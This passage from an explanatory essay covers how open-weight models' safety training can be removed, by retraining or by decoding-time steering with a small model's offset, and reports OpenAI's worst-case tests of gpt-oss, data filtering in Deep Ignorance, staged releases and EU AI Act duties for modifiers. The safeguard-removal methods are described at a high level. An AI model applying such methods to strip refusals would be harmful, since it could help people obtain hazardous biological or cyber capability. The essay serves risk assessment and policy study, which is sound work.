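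That is an inference from harmless tests, and there is reason to doubt it. The offset in those tests had to supply a skill that the large model lacked, such as reasoning at length. A released chat model already has its skills, and Qi and colleagues found that refusals depend heavily on the first few words of an answer, so an offset might not need to change much to remove them. This is also an inference, but it makes poor benchmark results weak evidence of safety.

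Decoding-time methods probably add little risk to a model that many people can afford to retrain, and more to one that many can run but few can retrain. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that removing safeguards increases dangerous capabilities more in larger models. Safeguards may therefore matter most in the models for which steering saves the most effort.

### Testing gpt-oss without its safeguards

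Developers can prepare for someone removing a model's safety training by measuring what the model could do without it. OpenAI did this before it released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models, in August 2025. According to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), developers had usually reported how often the released version of a model refused unsafe requests. Those figures don't cover retrained versions, and people had already published "uncensored" copies of many open-weight models.

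Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI imagined an attacker with technical expertise, specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to train a comparable model from scratch. They first retrained the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, to stop refusing requests. Its refusal rate on unsafe requests fell to nearly zero, and it could keep its scores on general tests. They then trained further versions to be as capable as possible in biology or cybersecurity, using the same reinforcement-learning software that OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models.

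They compared these versions with o3, a proprietary OpenAI model that the company had judged below its "High" capability level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The retrained gpt-oss scored lower than o3 on three of OpenAI's four biology tests and one point higher on the fourth. On four more tests, run with the non-profit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1, another open-weight model. In cybersecurity, retraining made little difference, and no version of gpt-oss outperformed o3.

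Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and letting the model use a web browser. An offset that removed refusals might reproduce part of the improvement without the expensive training, though these results don't show how much. In cybersecurity, the original model never refused the test tasks, so the offset would have had no refusals to remove.

According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that even the retrained model did not reach the High level in either field. On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues had not retrained the other open-weight models, so they may have underestimated what people could already do with them.

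At decoding time, the researchers tried taking the most common of many answers, which didn't help, and letting the model choose among several possible next steps, which raised scores by at most four points. They didn't test an offset from a small model, but they mention combining gpt-oss with other language models as one way an attacker might get better results than they did.

Steered models usually perform worse than directly tuned ones, so the results of direct tuning are probably a fair guide to the worst that steering could do. They aren't a strict upper limit, because an attacker could retrain a model and then steer it. Combining the two brought a slight gain in Zhang and colleagues' mathematics tests.

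Wallace and colleagues warn against relying only on comparisons with existing models. If each release is slightly more dangerous than the last, each can pass the comparison while the total risk becomes serious. The same could happen if each new method of removing safeguards is slightly cheaper than the last. The paper's test scores date from mid-2025, and the researchers expected that even small open-weight models might reach the High level if progress continued, so a developer can't assume that a newer model would pass the same tests.

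### Keeping hazardous knowledge out of the training data

Retraining and steering can both make a model willing to answer, but that is of little use to an attacker if the model lacks the information. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, mostly from the research group EleutherAI or the UK AI Security Institute, tried to build such a model by removing hazardous biology from its training data.

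Researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, on 550 billion tokens each. A program flagged any training document that contained at least two words from a list, which included "pathogen". For the main stage of training, the program removed every flagged document, about 8 per cent of the total. For the final stage, a small classifier reviewed the flagged documents for some models and put the harmless ones back. The filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing power used for training.

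The researchers tested the models with multiple-choice questions that experts wrote as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. The filtered models did much worse on these than an unfiltered one, with no apparent loss in other subjects. The researchers then retrained the models for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of text about the missing topics. Safeguards that developers add after the main training usually fail within a few hundred steps. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much retraining as the best of those safeguards. Training on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid the other safeguards but had no effect on the filtering.

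O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not many. The retraining took about 17 hours on two GPUs, and anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands. They think an attacker would have more trouble finding suitable text. The harmless material they used, together with its test questions, had cost other researchers more than $200,000 to produce.

The filtered models still did well when a question came with a passage containing the answer, so a search tool could make up for some of what they hadn't learned. Adding circuit breaking, which is training that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful material, largely prevented the models from using such passages. But no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the passages.

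Filtering also seems to work better on knowledge than on behaviour. When other researchers removed toxic text from training data, the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect the difference arises because scientific facts are precise and come from a small share of documents, while writing abuse takes no special knowledge. If they are right, filtering would do little to stop someone from steering a model into writing threats.

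The amount of material removed probably matters too. OpenAI filtered hazardous material out of gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared the model with o4-mini, for which OpenAI had not halved those datasets, and found no clear difference in biology.

One of O'Brien and colleagues' attacks altered the model's internal signals at decoding time. It was surprisingly effective on multiple-choice questions, but not when the researchers hid the list of options and scored each answer separately. None of the attacks in their main experiments used a second model's predictions.

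Filtering should still work fairly well against an offset. In Mitchell and colleagues' experiments, factual accuracy came mostly from the large model's pre-training. An offset might make a filtered model comply, but the large model would lack most of the relevant facts. The small model could supply some, as the news test with GPT-3.5 showed, but anyone who had a small model with the dangerous knowledge could query it directly. This is again inferred from harmless tests.

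Later assessments leave open how far the result extends. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, researchers don't yet understand which kinds of capabilities can be prevented by filtering. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists the real-world effectiveness of safeguards for open-weight models as a key gap in the evidence.

### Release decisions in 2026

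Tse and colleagues, who published their framework in November 2026, treat worst-case testing as necessary before an open release. They want developers to judge a model by what a well-resourced group could make it do. The tests should cover changes such as fine-tuning, editing the weights, merging models and steering. "Steering" often means altering a model's internal signals as it runs, but an offset from a small model would count too. Tse and colleagues report that current safeguards typically fail against this range of changes.

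*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) also describes such tests as necessary for judging real-world risks. It is less clear how to do them rigorously, and the *2026 Singapore Consensus* lists estimating a model's worst-case behaviour under realistic tampering as an unsolved problem.

Under the framework, a developer would publish a model's weights only if the risk were acceptable even after other people had modified the model to remove its safeguards. If the risk were tolerable only with further precautions, the developer would restrict access or release the model in stages. If the model crossed a red line, the developer would suspend the release. Open-weight models that exceed the best proprietary ones would receive the most intensive testing.

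Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages because people could use its abilities for harm as well as good. Selected security partners tested the model first, and Z.AI then widened access through its own service. The company published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. A staged release gives defenders time to prepare, but once the weights are public, the developer cannot stop people from steering or retraining the model.

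### Who is responsible under EU law

The EU's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, normally the company that developed it and put it on the market. All providers must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Providers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce systemic risks, such as threats to public safety. Someone who modifies a model can become the provider of the modified version, so these duties could fall on a company that uses a small model to weaken an open-weight model's refusals and sells the result in Europe.

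The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (published 18 July 2025) limit this to modifications that significantly change a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative criterion is whether the modification used more than a third of the computation used to train the original model. If the modifier can't find out or estimate that amount, the threshold is a third of $10^{25}$ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of $10^{23}$ for any other model.

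The guidelines give an approximate formula for the computation used to train a large language model:

$$C \approx 6PD$$

Here $P$ is the number of weights and $D$ is the number of training tokens. Suppose a developer trained a 70B model on 10 trillion tokens, and someone then tunes either that model or a 7B one on 100 million tokens.

| | Operations |
|---|---|
| Training the 70B model | 4.2 × 10²⁴ |
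| One-third threshold | 1.4 × 10²⁴ |
| Tuning the 70B model | 4.2 × 10¹⁹ |
| Tuning the 7B model | 4.2 × 10¹⁸ |

Tuning the 70B model directly uses about 1/33,000 of the threshold compute, so the compute test would miss most people who retrain a model to stop refusing, as well as those who steer it.

A system whose large model is unchanged is even further from the threshold. For models without systemic risk, the European Commission counts only computation that directly contributes to updating the model's weights. Proxy-tuning doesn't update the large model's weights, so its total would be zero. For models with systemic risk, the count includes all computation that contributed to the model's capabilities, except the training of auxiliary models such as reward models. In Mitchell and colleagues' theory, the small tuned and untuned models together act as a reward, so this exception probably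 covers them. This is an inference from general rules, and a court might disagree.

However, compute is only an indicator. Removing an advanced model's safety training could greatly change its systemic risk with very little computation, and the European Commission says it will assess each case individually. Its guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission's *General FAQ* describes modifiers as becoming providers only in "exceptional circumstances", which suggests that the Commission will rarely look beyond the threshold.

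A later document from the Commission's AI Office may be more flexible. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, obligations may shift depending on how much the model is modified and who has operational control over the resulting system. A company that runs a steered model has that control even if it doesn't change the weights.

Legal scholars have proposed other tests. According to *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026), Hacker and Holweg (2025) would count "jailbreaking and related interventions" as substantial modifications. That category might include an offset that overrides refusals. The 2026 paper objects that such proposals don't first define the model. Proxy-tuning modifies the model if "the model" means everything that produces the text, but not if it means only the large model's weights.

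The company in the example would still have some duties. Anyone who builds a system on another firm's model and sells it may be that system's provider, and must meet the rules for that type of system. A tool for screening job applicants, for instance, could fall under the rules for high-risk systems, which the EU has postponed for employment until 2 December 2027 (Mayer Brown, *EU AI Act News*, 2026). The provider rules wouldn't apply to someone who privately steers a model to cause harm, because that person isn't putting anything on the market, but criminal law might.

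That leaves most of the responsibility under the Act with the original developer. The developer of a model with systemic risk must test it, including with adversarial methods, even if it publishes the weights. The European Commission justifies its one-third threshold partly by arguing that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the risk. This implies that providers should foresee the effects of smaller changes, which would include cheap retraining and perhaps steering. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers that don't meet their obligations.
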